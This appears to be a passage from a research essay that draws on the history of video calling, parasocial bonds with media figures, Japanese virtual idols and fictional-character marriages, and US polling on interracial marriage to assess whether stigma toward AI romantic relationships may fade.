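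Reluctance at home cannot explain most of what happened after 1970, because AT&T was selling mainly to businesses. Bell Labs expected large corporations to subscribe first and households to follow gradually, and AT&T soon conceded that general residential use would probably not come until the 1990s. The home market that housewives supposedly refused barely existed. Noll's point about need is more persuasive for offices. Elton reports that companies had already committed large sums to video when laboratory researchers found that the picture added much less to business meetings than the companies had assumed. In 1991 audio conferencing still earned much more than video.

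### From webcams to lockdown

Three years after Noll's article, Kraut and Fish (1995) replied in *Prospects for video telephony* that he had overstated the failure. They pointed to falling costs, better standards and field trials in which people kept using video phones, and they expected home use to consist mostly of routine social calls. Larry Roberts, who helped build the internet's predecessor, had forecast in 1992 that video conferencing and video on demand would not amount to much until 2005. According to Elon University, the computer scientist Gordon Bell cited this forecast in 1995 as one that the internet was already proving wrong. Roberts's date turned out to be about right for video calls.

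Skype launched in August 2003 as a voice service and added video a little over two years later. Apple's FaceTime followed in 2010. By then video calling needed no separate machine, because laptops and phones already had a camera, a screen and a connection, and its price had fallen almost to zero for anyone who owned such a device. In the early years of internet calling, *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* described calls with both voice and picture as a niche product, popular with homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley. Like gay men and lesbians on dating sites, these early users had an unusually strong need for the service.

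Pew Research Center's *Video calling and video chat* gives the first good national figure. In August and September 2010, forty years after the Pittsburgh launch, video calling was free and familiar, but 19% of American adults had ever made a video call, online or by mobile phone. Among internet users, 23% had made one online, up from 20% in April 2009, a rise within the survey's margin of error. Only 4% of internet users made a video call on a typical day.

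Pew Research Center's *The Internet and the Pandemic* reports that by April 2021, 81% of adults had made a video call since the coronavirus outbreak began. The difference between this figure and the earlier survey's 19% is not a reliable measure of the pandemic's effect, because the surveys are more than ten years apart and the 2021 figure leaves out people who had made video calls only before the pandemic.

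The 2021 survey gives some indication of how much use had risen before the pandemic. When Pew asked whether people had used technology or the internet in ways that were new or different for them, 59% said no. Since 81% had made video calls, at least 40% of adults must have made video calls and also answered no (81 + 59 − 100). Some of them may have forgotten or misread the question, but most had probably made video calls before. If so, use had at least doubled between 2010 and early 2020, and the pandemic brought in no more than about 40% of adults. Some of that 40% were probably earlier callers trying Zoom for the first time. The rise before the pandemic may therefore have been about as large as the jump during it.

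The shock's effect is clearer in how often people made video calls. About one adult in five made them daily or more often during the pandemic, compared with the 4% of internet users who had made one on a typical day in 2010. Much of this calling was required for work, because employers had closed their offices. Among those working from home all or most of the time, 46% were on video calls about daily or more, against 13% of those who worked but never from home. A forecaster in 2019 could have extended the earlier trend perfectly and still missed the jump, because nothing in the history of video calling indicated when offices would shut. The same outbreak produced no visible surge in first-time users of dating apps, so a shock that makes one technology compulsory may do little to spread another.

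### Intimacy and remaining discomfort

Molnar claimed in 1969 that regular users of the Picturephone sensed "an enhanced feeling of proximity and intimacy" once they stopped being self-conscious. Families who lived apart were the most likely to want that, as readers pointed out in letters to the *New York Times* after Noll dismissed the videophone there in 1992. By 2021 many people had tried video calling. A 24-year-old woman told Pew she had dated someone over FaceTime for three months. A 39-year-old held a monthly group call with friends she used to see twice a year, and said she was closer to them than ever. Another woman's family met on Zoom every two weeks to check that everyone was all right.

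In the survey overall, 59% of adults said video calls had helped them at least a little to stay connected with family and friends, compared with 65% for voice calls and 71% for text messages. The question did not separate romantic partners from other people, so the answers don't show how much couples relied on video. A quarter of adults felt less close to their close family than before the pandemic, and 22% felt closer.

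In March 2020, 27% of Americans expected digital contact, by phone or online, to be just as good as meeting in person. A year later, only 17% said it had been, while 68% called it useful but no replacement. Among people who had made video calls, Pew Research Center found that 40% felt worn out by them at least sometimes. Callers under 30 were more likely than older ones to say so, though they also made more calls. Pew's *As telework continues for many U.S. workers* (2022) covers workers who could mainly do their jobs from home and often used online platforms to connect with colleagues. In January 2022, about a quarter of them were worn out by video calls, and most were fine with the time they spent on them. These groups differ too much to show whether fatigue was fading. In both, people were complaining about the number of calls, which does not mean they thought less of others who made them.

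### A case about timing

Later events went against the strong form of Noll's argument, that people did not want to be seen on calls. Once the price had collapsed and nearly everyone owned a camera, people made video calls in large numbers. This suggests that price, picture quality and the size of the network had held the Picturephone back more than he allowed. He was closer to the truth about everyday use, since even in 2010, when video calls could be made for free, very few people made one on a given day.

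Elton distinguishes between a service and its class. One company's product is more likely to fail than every product of its kind. AT&T's forecasts for the Picturephone failed completely, but the *Bell System Technical Journal* (1971) predicted that it would eventually become "an accepted, normal mode" of communication, and video calling did. That second forecast had no date, so it was useless to anyone deciding whether to build a network in 1971. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure*, observed that when a bold project fails, others continue in the same direction. Likewise, the closure of one app for an intimate technology is weak evidence about whether people will accept the practice.

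Video calling took 57 years to get from the World's Fair to 81% use in 2021, but only 18 from Skype's launch. The longer figure would be a poor guide to AI relationships, because the conditions that delayed video calling are absent. A chatbot runs on a phone the user already has and is useful even if nobody else has signed up, so its use can spread much faster than the Picturephone's did.

The history of video calling is nearly useless for forecasting whether stigma will fade. *Anatomy of a failure* found that customers responded favourably to the Picturephone but did not want to use it themselves, so acceptance was probably high while use was close to zero. By contrast, many new couples were already meeting through online dating in 2005, while a sizeable minority looked down on its customers. The embarrassment around the Picturephone was about an unmade bed or dirty dishes in the background,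 and a caller could avoid it by pressing a button. People in AI relationships fear that others will judge the relationship itself, and video calling never had to overcome that kind of judgment.

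## Parasocial relationships with media figures

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that a person feels with a media figure who does not know them, such as a newsreader, a film star or a character in a novel. Outsiders have little reason to find an attachment between people on a video call odd, because the two usually know each other already. A bond with a media figure seems odder, which makes parasocial relationships a closer comparison for AI relationships than video calls are.

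### Intimacy at a distance

The social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial relationships in their 1956 essay *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, published in the journal *Psychiatry*. They based it on observation of radio and television personalities and ran no experiments, according to AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*. They wrote that the new mass media "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*).

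They focused mainly on hosts who appeared as themselves and described how such hosts produce the illusion. The host makes small talk straight into the camera and leaves pauses, as if the viewer had answered. He treats the band and the assistants as old friends, so the viewer seems to have joined their circle. He may walk into the studio audience, whose laughter also shows people at home how to respond. The camera takes the position of someone in the room. The host comes back at the same hour every week, so after a year or two a loyal viewer feels they share a past with him.

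The extreme case was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme of the early 1950s in which a woman with a seductive voice complained about her lack of a love life. According to Hachette Learning's *The changing nature of celebrity relationships*, male listeners sent her sackloads of marriage offers every week, although they knew only her voice.

Horton and Wohl thought most of these bonds were harmless. In their view, the bonds added to an ordinary social life for most of the audience, and could make up for some of what was missing for people who were isolated, shy or housebound. They called a bond "pathological" only when it replaced a person's own social life and defied reality. A man who proposed to the Lonesome Gal might fit that description, but one who merely looked forward to her programme would not.

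Later researchers noticed that the essay gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that people form these bonds because they lack real ones, in which case the bonds should be fairly rare and a sign that something is wrong. The other is that the techniques work on nearly everybody, in which case the bonds should be common and reveal little about the person. In 1985 Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell tested this on viewers of local television news, using a questionnaire with statements such as that the newscaster seemed a natural, down-to-earth person. Lonelier viewers did not score higher on it.

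### How common the bonds are

Research on parasocial relationships was sparse for decades and then grew quickly. In *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, Forster (2023) reports that researchers have found these bonds in every genre and on every platform they have studied. She also acknowledges that many studies claiming to measure parasocial relationships actually measure a related concept, such as liking a celebrity or wanting to resemble one.

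*People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the better estimates of how common parasocial relationships are. Of 1,087 adults in the United States and Britain recruited through a paid research panel, 52% reported at least one strong parasocial relationship. Across the full sample, 36% had one with a YouTube creator, 40% had one with another kind of figure, such as a celebrity or a fictional character, and 24% had both. The panel is not a random sample of either country, but participants were not recruited for being fans.

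The researchers also measured how useful such bonds feel. Participants named someone close to them, an acquaintance, a media figure they felt they knew well and one they hardly knew, then rated each on a seven-point scale for things like cheering them up when they were sad. Close friends and relatives came first, the familiar media figure second, the acquaintance third and the unfamiliar figure last. The order was the same among 1,688 people whom ten YouTube creators recruited from their own audiences and among 501 members of the panel who had a strong bond.

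Some of that order comes from the instructions, which favoured the media figure by asking participants to choose one they might want to confide in and an acquaintance they would be unlikely to confide in. The ratings also measure only beliefs about who would help. In a third study, 896 people wrote about a time when someone close had either hurt or supported them, then rated how responsive their favourite creator was to their needs. Being reminded of the hurt made no difference overall, but it slightly raised the ratings given by people with high self-esteem. That fits poorly with the idea that only people with nobody else turn to media figures.

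### Celebrity worship

A separate line of work treats strong attachment as close to an illness. Its main instrument is the Celebrity Attitude Scale, which uses 23 statements to sort admiration into three levels, the highest labeled "borderline pathological". The theory behind it holds that people who lack close relationships or a firm sense of themselves can become absorbed in a celebrity and then, like addicts, need more and more involvement.

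McCutcheon and Aruguete (2021), in *Is Celebrity Worship Increasing Over Time?*, collected 35 American samples that had taken a test of celebrity worship since 2001. They counted anyone who scored just above the midpoint of a level or higher as a worshipper, and found steep increases between the five earliest samples they averaged and the five latest.

| Level | Typical statement | Earliest samples (2001–2012) | Latest samples (2021) |
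|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment-social | Enjoys discussing the celebrity with friends | 24.7% | 54.8% |
| Intense-personal | Has frequent, unwanted thoughts about the celebrity | 4.0% | 31.9% |
| Borderline-pathological | Often feels compelled to learn the celebrity's habits | 6.3% | 26.6% |

These figures are much less reliable than they look. Some samples were students filling in paper forms and others were adults doing paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened only in 2005, so the type of respondent changed along with the year. The 2021 samples also differ widely. The intense-personal share was about 10% in two of them and 54% in another, where it exceeded the share who reached the mild level. That should not happen if people reach the mild level before the intense one. The year of publication accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between samples.

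Reported attachment may still have increased somewhat, since even the lowest 2021 samples are above the early average. Other researchers, including Ahadi and colleagues (2025), have treated the trend as established. But it only describes how attached people say they are, and the stigma they face from others could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### When the media figure can answer

Performers can now reply to their audiences, though Horton and Wohl took it for granted that they could not. On the streaming site Twitch, viewers type into a live chat and the streamer answers some of them aloud. Korean music agencies sell subscriptions to apps such as Bubble, where a singer writes one message to all subscribers and it appears on each fan's phone as if it were a private conversation, sometimes with the fan's nickname filled in. On OnlyFans, a site best known for sexual content, customers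 pay creators a monthly fee and can buy private messages, which hired staff sometimes write in the creator's name.

In the introduction, Forster asks where the parasocial stops in borderline cases. Someone with 5,000 followers may "like" a follower's comment or answer it in the next video. A student may sit in the back row of a lecture with 300 others and never meet the professor. The handbook's contributors mostly decline to draw a line. One of them, David Giles, argues that social and parasocial elements mix within the same relationship.

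Even when creators reply, these relationships seem to remain one-sided. If the person with 5,000 followers writes 60 replies a day, each follower would hear from them about once every twelve weeks, while a keen follower might write every morning. Paying can move someone up the queue, but the creator's time is still limited. Users of AI companions don't have to queue for a reply, unlike followers of even the most accessible streamer.

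There is little sign so far that the chance of a reply has changed how the bond feels. Lotun and colleagues found the same pattern for YouTube creators, who might answer a comment, as for celebrities and fictional characters, who mostly will not. But they did not separate out viewers who had received an answer, which is where a difference would show.

### The word in common speech

"Parasocial" was an academic term for most of its history, and Forster dates its arrival in mainstream American newspapers to around 2020. Cambridge Dictionary (2025) added it in 2023, after its editors saw it in news articles and on social media, and chose it as word of the year for 2025. The definition quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) covers a connection that someone feels with a famous person they do not know, a fictional character or an artificial intelligence.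 Artificial intelligence was added to the definition in September 2025.

Much of the interest that year followed the singer Taylor Swift's engagement in August. Fans reacted as if a close friend had texted them the news, according to The Nightly's *What does parasocial mean?* (2025), and many added that they were "not being parasocial about it". This suggests that they saw the word as a criticism, since people do not usually deny something they consider neutral. A CNN report also has a negative headline, *Cambridge Dictionary's 2025 word of the year captures an 'unhealthy' modern phenomenon* (Guy, 2025). In popular use, the word seems to have become more disapproving than the 1956 term mostly was, and fans use it for an excess that they see in other people. Some of the denials were surely jokes, however, and the large number of posts is better evidence of what people were discussing than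 of what the public believes.

### Whether the stigma faded

No pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about parasocial relationships over several years, as Pew has about online dating. Any claim about whether the stigma has faded therefore rests on indirect evidence.

For mild attachment, that evidence mostly suggests that people regard it as ordinary. Around half of adults in a broad sample report a strong bond when asked, and health writers now reassure them. Harvard Health's *Do parasocial relationships fill a loneliness gap?*, for example, describes these bonds as a nice complement to a person's life. Lotun and colleagues contrast psychologists' current view with an older one, which held that people formed such bonds as a poor substitute for real relationships they could not get. But Horton and Wohl had already described most bonds as a complement seventy years ago,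 so the mild form may never have carried much stigma.

Parasocial relationships still carry some stigma. In *Investigating Bias Toward People with Parasocial Relationships*, Scherer and Iannone (2022) gave 202 participants a short description of someone who had either a real-life friend or a parasocial relationship. Participants found the person with the parasocial relationship less socially attractive. Those who had such a relationship themselves judged that person less harshly, much as users of dating sites think better of online dating than non-users do. In *Experiencia parasocial en población española*, Pérez Baeza (2023) gave a similar bias scale, with slightly altered wording, to two small groups in Spain. That is the closest thing to a repeat measurement, but it can't show a trend.

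Thriveworks, a therapy company, reported that 51% of Americans had probably been in a parasocial relationship but only 16% admitted it. The gap could reflect shame, but it could as easily mean that people did not recognize the term or disagreed with the company's definition. The company also has a commercial interest in finding hidden attachments.

Forster has written a book about romantic attachment to media figures, for which she ran three surveys and a set of in-depth interviews, according to Chapman University, where she works. Whether anyone minds a crush on a singer probably depends on the age of the person who has it. Gayle Stever, a psychologist who studies fans, explains in National Geographic's *What are parasocial relationships doing to our brains?* that adolescents can use such crushes to practise adult feelings at a safe distance. That explanation doesn't excuse a crush at forty.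 The same article recounts how fandom came to be associated with youth and immaturity, even though plenty of adults took part.

Studies of adults who are in love with media figures tend to focus on deficits and problems. PsyPost's *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters* covers studies in which single people reported more love and physical attraction toward film characters than people with partners did. PsyPost's *Vulnerable narcissism is linked to intense celebrity worship via parasocial relationships* reports on a study linking extreme attachment to hidden shame and sensitivity to criticism. *Parasocial jealousy is real* (Dolan, 2025) describes fans who felt jealous when a celebrity they were attracted to started a relationship. These correlations may be sound, but they also reinforce the association between strong parasocial attachment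 and personal failings, which contributes to stigma.

There is little direct evidence that others look down on people with romantic parasocial attachments. *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia* (2021) analysed 71 online discussions of love for fictional characters and found stigma to be one of five main themes, but people who discuss the subject online may be those who have faced the most ridicule. Scherer and Iannone compared parasocial bonds with friendships, not romances. Mild parasocial bonds are probably accepted while romantic ones are mocked, which fits the evidence above, but nobody seems to have measured the difference by asking the same people about both.

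### Forecasting the mild and strong forms separately

Most people have felt some form of parasocial attachment, but this seems to have done very little to make it more acceptable for an adult to be seriously in love with a performer. A forecaster should therefore expect the mild form of a new practice to become more accepted than the strong form, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. If most adults came to use chatbots for advice or comfort, that would be weak evidence that people would accept AI relationships.

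Online dating did not split like this, probably because its strong form is an ordinary couple. Someone who distrusted dating sites could go to the wedding of a couple who met on one and see that it had worked. A parasocial romance gives friends nothing similar to witness, so having more of them around does not change minds the way knowing a married couple from Match.com may have.

Any estimate of how long acceptance takes should also include this case, a failure that is easy to leave out. Men were proposing marriage to the Lonesome Gal seventy-five years ago, and such proposals are still considered unusual.

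How far the parallel extends to AI depends on why people object to strong parasocial attachments. If they think it foolish to love someone who will never answer, much of the objection does not apply to a chatbot, which answers at once. If they object because no other person has chosen to love the fan back, the same objection applies to an AI relationship, arguably with more force, since a celebrity could at least have chosen to.

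## Virtual idols and fictional partners

A virtual idol is a performer who appears as an animated or synthesized character. Some people fall in love with virtual idols, or with characters from games, comics and cartoons, and a few have held weddings with them. Those who regard the attraction as part of their sexuality often call themselves fictosexual. These cases are closer to AI relationships than celebrity crushes are, because a fictional character cannot choose anyone.

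Japanese companies have sold romance with fictional characters for more than thirty years, and virtual idols in Japan now give concerts and promote tourism. Thirty years is long enough to see whether a public that accepts these characters as entertainment also comes to accept people who love them.

### Who performs the characters

The games company Konami popularized dating simulations in 1994 with *Tokimeki Memorial*, in which the player tries to win a classmate's affection before graduation. Such games usually ended once the classmate accepted. In Konami's *LovePlus*, released for a handheld console in September 2009, the relationship began at that point. The game followed the console's clock, so a player who had promised a date on Sunday morning had to play the game then. Writers scripted and actresses recorded everything the three available girlfriends could say. Within three months of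 the release, a man calling himself SAL9000 held a wedding with one of the characters. The next summer, the seaside resort of Atami ran a joint campaign with Konami for players who wanted to take their girlfriends on holiday.

Hatsune Miku is a virtual singer. The software company Crypton Future Media released the character in 2007 as the face of a singing synthesizer built from an actress's recorded syllables. The software sings whatever melody and lyrics a buyer enters, so amateurs wrote much of Miku's repertoire. At concerts, a projector shows the animated character on a transparent screen, usually in front of a live band.

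Kizuna AI, who appeared on YouTube in December 2016, claimed to be an artificial intelligence, but an actress supplied the voice and movements. The character called itself a "virtual YouTuber", which became "VTuber". Okamoto (2025) explains in *Diving Into the VTuber World* that VTubers generally have a person behind the avatar who talks with viewers live. Okamoto, a researcher at Kindai University, is a VTuber who lectures online as a zombie professor.

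China has both software singers and virtual idols played by hidden performers. Luo Tianyi, a software singer like Miku, appeared in 2012 and performed on state television's Spring Festival Gala in 2021. The virtual girl group A-Soul, launched in 2020, had five hidden performers in motion-capture suits. When its managers announced in 2022 that one member would stop appearing, fans searched for the woman behind the character and protested her working conditions.

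| Character or game | From | Voice and movement | Can it answer one particular fan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatsune Miku | 2007 | Singing software and animation | No |
| *LovePlus* | 2009 | Recorded lines and scripted scenes | Yes, from the script |
| Luo Tianyi | 2012 | Singing software and animation | No |
| Kizuna AI and most VTubers | 2016 | A hidden human performer | Sometimes |
| Miku on the Gatebox device | 2017 | Software in a desktop projector | Yes, with simple phrases, until 2020 |
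| A-Soul | 2020 | Five hidden human performers | Sometimes |

A VTuber's fan is much like the fan of a streamer who never shows their face. The A-Soul protests suggest that some of the fans' affection was for the performer. The closest precedents for an AI companion are *LovePlus* and the Gatebox version of Miku, which could respond without a human performer. Most of the large market figures come from VTubers, so they are weaker evidence about artificial partners than they seem.

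### How large the entertainment became

According to Okamoto, the analytics firm User Local counted 1,000 VTubers in March 2018, 10,000 by January 2020 and 20,000 by November 2022. A separate compilation put the number of active accounts at about 60,000 at the end of 2024, though it may have counted differently. Yano Research Institute estimated the Japanese market at ¥80 billion in 2023 and projected ¥126 billion for 2025, more than four times the 2020 figure. The largest share of that money goes on merchandise, music and audio, which fans can buy without any romantic attachment.

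The audience now extends well beyond enthusiasts. In October 2025 Kizuna AI's channel had 3.07 million subscribers, nearly five times as many as the most popular channel run by a Japanese party leader. Japan's national tourism organization used the character in a 2018 campaign to attract American visitors.

The clearest case of commercial influence is Shima Spain Village, a theme park in Mie Prefecture. According to NLI Research Institute (2023), the park had so few visitors that in 2019 its website advertised almost no waiting time. In late 2021 the VTuber Suō Sango praised it in a stream. The park's Twitter following then grew from 15,000 to about 50,000, and in spring 2023 it ran a joint campaign with her. Okamoto reports that visitor numbers nearly doubled from the year before and that the churros she featured sold at more than 30 times the usual rate. The doubling probably overstates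 her influence, because the park started from a low base and the previous year was during the pandemic.

Miku has also gained an audience in North America. Baseel (2026), in *Hatsune Miku continues to win over America*, recalls that in 2007 the character's appeal seemed unlikely to reach much beyond Akihabara, Tokyo's district for anime and game fans. The 2026 North American tour drew 100,000 people, and Miku now has an American breakfast cereal, though it is sold by a fan merchandise chain and not in ordinary supermarkets.

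### Akihiko Kondo's marriage

The best-documented case of a fictional partner is Akihiko Kondo, a Tokyo school administrator who married Hatsune Miku in November 2018, at age 35. Colleagues had bullied him at an earlier job, and he was on sick leave when he saw Miku singing on television. He credits the character with his recovery. He later bought a Gatebox, a glass cylinder in which a small projected character moves and holds simple conversations. In Orato's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024), Kondo describes the projected Miku clasping her hands and bowing, which he took as consent to the marriage.

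The ceremony, in a Tokyo hall, cost two million yen, or about $17,600. Around 40 guests came, according to Oman Observer's *Crazy in love?* (2018). A cat-sized stuffed doll, dressed in white with the wedding ring around its wrist, represented Miku. SoraNews24 (2018) reported that Kondo recovered about 40% of the cost from the cash that guests customarily give at Japanese weddings.

Couples in Japan marry legally by registering at a municipal office, and a wedding ceremony alone has no legal effect. Kondo could not register because the law does not recognize marriage to a character. Gatebox gave him a document recognizing the union, but it has no legal force. The company also offered family benefits to employees who married characters. Both the document and the benefits were good publicity for a firm that sold characters to live with, so they are weak evidence of what other employers would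 have done.

Kondo's mother refused the invitation to his wedding, and none of his relatives attended. Ryall (2023), in *Japan*, reports that his sister and her husband disapproved too. The venue he first chose asked him not to post pictures because it feared other couples would cancel their bookings. Strangers sent him death threats, and a senior colleague told him to stop talking to the press. Kondo refused, and the atmosphere at work deteriorated. But he found younger colleagues more understanding than older ones, and many pupils at the secondary school where he worked celebrated with him.

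In 2020 Gatebox stopped supporting the software, so Kondo could no longer talk to Miku. Latin Times mistakenly called this a glitch. At the time of the wedding, he had distinguished between Miku as a concept, whom he loved, and "the Miku of my house", whom he had married (quoted by HuffPost). The shutdown took away only the Miku he had married. Replika's users faced something similar when their chatbot changed in 2023.

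Kondo remained attached to Miku after the loss. By 2023 he was eating breakfast with a life-size Miku doll, saying "I'm home" to it in the evening and taking it on weekend drives, and he used a wheelchair to move it. Otaku USA Magazine's *Man Who Married Hatsune Miku Marks 6th Wedding Anniversary* describes the cake he ordered in 2024. A 2022 profile in The Japan Times presents him as an ordinary man, apart from his marriage, with friends and a steady job.

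His motives are less clear than these accounts suggest. PC Gamer's *Man wed to digital icon Hatsune Miku in real life causes uproar* reports that Kondo admitted he had married Miku mostly because he could. He may have been joking or trying to provoke. If he meant it, the wedding was partly a public statement, and some of the hostility may have been a reaction to the publicity.

### How many people love a character

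Ryall cites a 2017 study by the Japanese Association for Sex Education in which more than 10% of males and females aged 16 to 29 had felt romantic love for an anime or game character. The highest figure was just over 17%, among female university students. The age range doesn't match the sample described in the association's *青少年の性行動の不活性化と多様性* (2019), which consists of 12,925 pupils and students, a third of them in junior high school. Ryall's figures may exclude the youngest group or come from a separate analysis.

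The method suited an embarrassing subject, because fieldworkers whom the pupils did not know handed out paper questionnaires in envelopes, and teachers normally left the room. But only schools that agreed to help took part, and the survey excluded young people who had left education. The Japanese Association for Sex Education's *ポストコロナ時代の青少年の性行動* (2025) shows that the next survey, of 12,562 pupils and students in 2023 and 2024, included a question on whether they had ever had such feelings. "Ever" covers a crush at the age of eleven as well as a lasting attachment, so the number of people who regard a character as a partner must be much smaller than the number who answered yes.

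A similar figure has appeared for AI. *32岁女子与AI“男友”在日本举行婚礼！专家警告* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that Masahiro Yamada, a sociologist at Chuo University, surveyed more than 8,200 Japanese people aged 20 to 59 and found that nearly 17% had at some time had feelings resembling love for an AI. The Chinese newspaper took this from a broadcaster's report and does not give the wording of the question. "Resembling love" is also a much looser standard than being in an AI relationship.

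These surveys asked people only about their own feelings, so none of them measures acceptance in the strict sense. The evidence on stigma comes mainly from people who have felt it. *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, by Veli-Matti Karhulahti and Tanja Välisalo, analysed 1,667 messages posted on 28 English-language forums between 2009 and 2018. The researchers found the discussions by searching for words such as "fictosexual", so the sample favours people who already use the label. A check of 24 later discussions produced no new themes.

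Few of the people who wrote about their own feelings confused fiction with reality, and some found it painful that the character did not exist. Many said they could not talk about their feelings to anyone offline. Others valued the safety of a partner who could never reject or betray them.

On fan forums, people kept telling each other that loving a character was normal and common. Posters on general discussion forums often treated it as a problem, and only 23% of the comments there came from people who had experienced it, compared with more than half on every other type of forum. Some fans were ashamed too. One person defended a crush on a character from a romance game because other members of the same community had said they were ashamed of theirs.

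Newer research may be less likely to treat the attraction as a defect. *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos* (Dolan, 2026) covers a study suggesting that attraction to fictional characters may work through the same psychological mechanisms as attraction between people. That would make the attraction easier to understand, but relatives who understand it may still not accept the relationship or attend a wedding.

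### Whether one acceptance led to the other

If accepting virtual idols as entertainment led people to accept them as partners, reactions to people like Kondo should have softened as the industry grew, but there is little evidence that they did. Eleven years after Miku's debut, a wedding venue expected photographs of a man marrying the character to drive customers away. Five years later, a theme park correctly expected a character's endorsement to attract customers. Both businesses were guessing what the public would tolerate, and both had good reason to guess carefully.

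The number of VTubers rose twentyfold between March 2018 and November 2022. Yet in 2023 Kondo was still campaigning against what he called the persecution of fictosexuals. The association he founded that year had four members, although one in ten students had reported such feelings in a survey. But the association was only months old, and few people join campaign groups.

Weddings to fictional characters still make the news. Yurina Noguchi held a symbolic one in 2025 with Klaus, a character she had created in ChatGPT, according to Metropolis Japan's *Woman Marries ChatGPT AI Character After He Proposed* (2026). In September 2026 a Frenchwoman in Japan had a Shinto ceremony with Katsuki Bakugo, from the comic *My Hero Academia*. Qué!'s *Boda con un personaje de manga en Japón* (2026) reports that the ceremony had no legal force, and Qué!'s *Una francesa se casa en Japón con Bakugo, de 'My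 Hero Academia'* (2026) presents it as reopening a debate about fictosexuality. SAL9000's wedding had been a novelty seventeen years earlier. The coverage is weak evidence of disapproval, because editors like odd stories whatever their readers think of them, but it does show that the practice is still unusual enough to report.

The best argument that attitudes have changed comes from Izumi Tsuji, a sociologist at Chuo University, who told Ryall that many young Japanese now see nothing odd in a person being fictosexual, while older people are less understanding. Kondo's experience at work is consistent with this. Neither is a measurement, though, and pupils who congratulate a member of staff may do so only out of kindness. If Tsuji is right, acceptance would grow over decades as younger generations replace older ones.

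Virtual idol entertainment was not enough to make fictional partners socially acceptable within about fifteen years, though it may have helped among fans and young people. People can enjoy Miku's concerts without forming any view of Kondo. Without repeated polling on love for fictional characters, a slow rise in acceptance could easily have gone unnoticed.

Kondo's case is also an imperfect guide to how people judge artificial partners. Miku's official age is 16, and some of the disgust may have been about a man of 35 marrying a character drawn as a teenager. Most AI companions would not provoke that objection. Kondo's relatives stayed away when he married Miku even though his Miku device could talk, which is slight evidence against the idea that outsiders object mainly to a partner that can't respond. But it could say only simple phrases, while a current chatbot can hold a conversation.

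### How far the Japanese case carries

The entertainment has spread abroad much more readily than most people would have predicted in 2007. Okamoto cites an estimate by the research firm Global Information that puts the world VTuber market at $1.35 billion in 2023. Yano's figure for Japan converts to about $570 million at that year's exchange rate, a little over 40% of the total. The two firms may define the market differently, but much of the demand seems to be outside Japan.

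Stigma against loving a character also exists outside Japan, since the forum users whom Karhulahti and Välisalo studied were writing in English. But Japan has argued about it for longer, with public controversy over *otaku*, the devoted fans of anime, comics and games, dating from the 1980s. The anthropologist Patrick Galbraith, whose work Karhulahti and Välisalo discuss, describes a long-standing Japanese concern that desire for characters is antisocial because it draws people away from each other. The psychiatrist Tamaki Saitō argues that otaku are unusually aware that what they desire is fictional. Japan has evidently not settled the matter despite forty years of debate and a huge industry, which is a reason to doubt that a country new to such characters would settle it quickly.

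Fictional partners may also be less popular where young people date more. The share of Japanese high-school girls who had ever been on a date fell from 62% in 2005 to 52% in 2023, according to the Japanese Association for Sex Education. The fall began at about the time that Miku and *LovePlus* appeared, but fictional partners may have filled a gap that had other causes. Yukari Ishikawa, a sociologist who worked on the 2017 survey, pointed to young people's worries about financial independence and their strong belief that sex requires love as reasons why fewer of them were having sex.

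Direct comparisons between countries are scarce. Alongside the 2017 Japanese survey, researchers in Shanghai gave nearly the same questionnaire to 5,335 young people in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The results they presented in Tokyo covered dating, premarital sex and sex education, but not love for fictional characters.

For AI romance, there is at least one cross-country survey. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) covers nearly 10,000 people in six large economies, including Japan, the United States and Germany. Almost half of the young adults thought AI romantic companionship would make people happier over the next decade, against a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Tsuji described the same age pattern for fictional partners, but here the evidence is not only from Japan. However, the question was about the effect of AI romance on happiness, and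 someone can expect it to comfort lonely people without wanting a son or daughter to marry a chatbot.

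## Norms about marriage, sexuality and reproduction

Some people expect the law to recognize marriages like Akihiko Kondo's one day. In 2016 Adrian Cheok, a professor at City University London, backed a prediction that marriage between humans and robots would be legal by 2050. *Humans Marrying Robots?* (Berenson, 2016) quotes him as saying that "society does progress and change very rapidly." His examples were that people had thought same-sex marriage outrageous 35 years earlier, and that some American states had banned marriages between Black and white people until the 1970s.

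The last state bans on interracial marriage actually fell in 1967, but the larger problem is that Cheok named two norms that changed and none that stayed the same. American pollsters, especially Gallup, have asked about marriage, sex and reproduction for decades, which makes a fairer test possible. No other comparison for AI relationships has such a long record of public opinion about other people's conduct.

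### Interracial marriage

Gallup first asked about marriages between Black and white people in 1958, when 4% of Americans approved. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports approval of 20% in 1968, 64% in 1997 and 87% in 2013. The question comes close to measuring acceptance in the strict sense.

In an earlier analysis, Gallup reported that more Americans disapproved than approved of interracial marriage until 1983, and that approval did not pass 50% until 1997. A forecaster who dated the change in opinion by the change in the law would have placed majority approval thirty years too early. Approval also differed widely by race. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults approved, against 17% of white adults, so most of the later rise came from white Americans adopting a view that most other Americans already held.

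### New generations and changed minds

Public opinion can change through cohort replacement, in which younger generations replace older ones without anyone changing their mind, or through a period effect, in which people of all ages shift their views at about the same time. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) distinguishes the two by each generation's average attitude, which stays the same under pure replacement and moves in parallel with the others under a pure period effect. The two can also combine, with younger people responding more strongly to the same events, and the researchers found this combination most often in data from before 2020.

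Gallup's figures on interracial marriage allow a rough version of this test.

| Age | 1991 | 2002 | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 64% | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| 30–49 | 56% | 75% | 91% | 97% |
| 50 and over | 27% | 44% | 78% | 91% |

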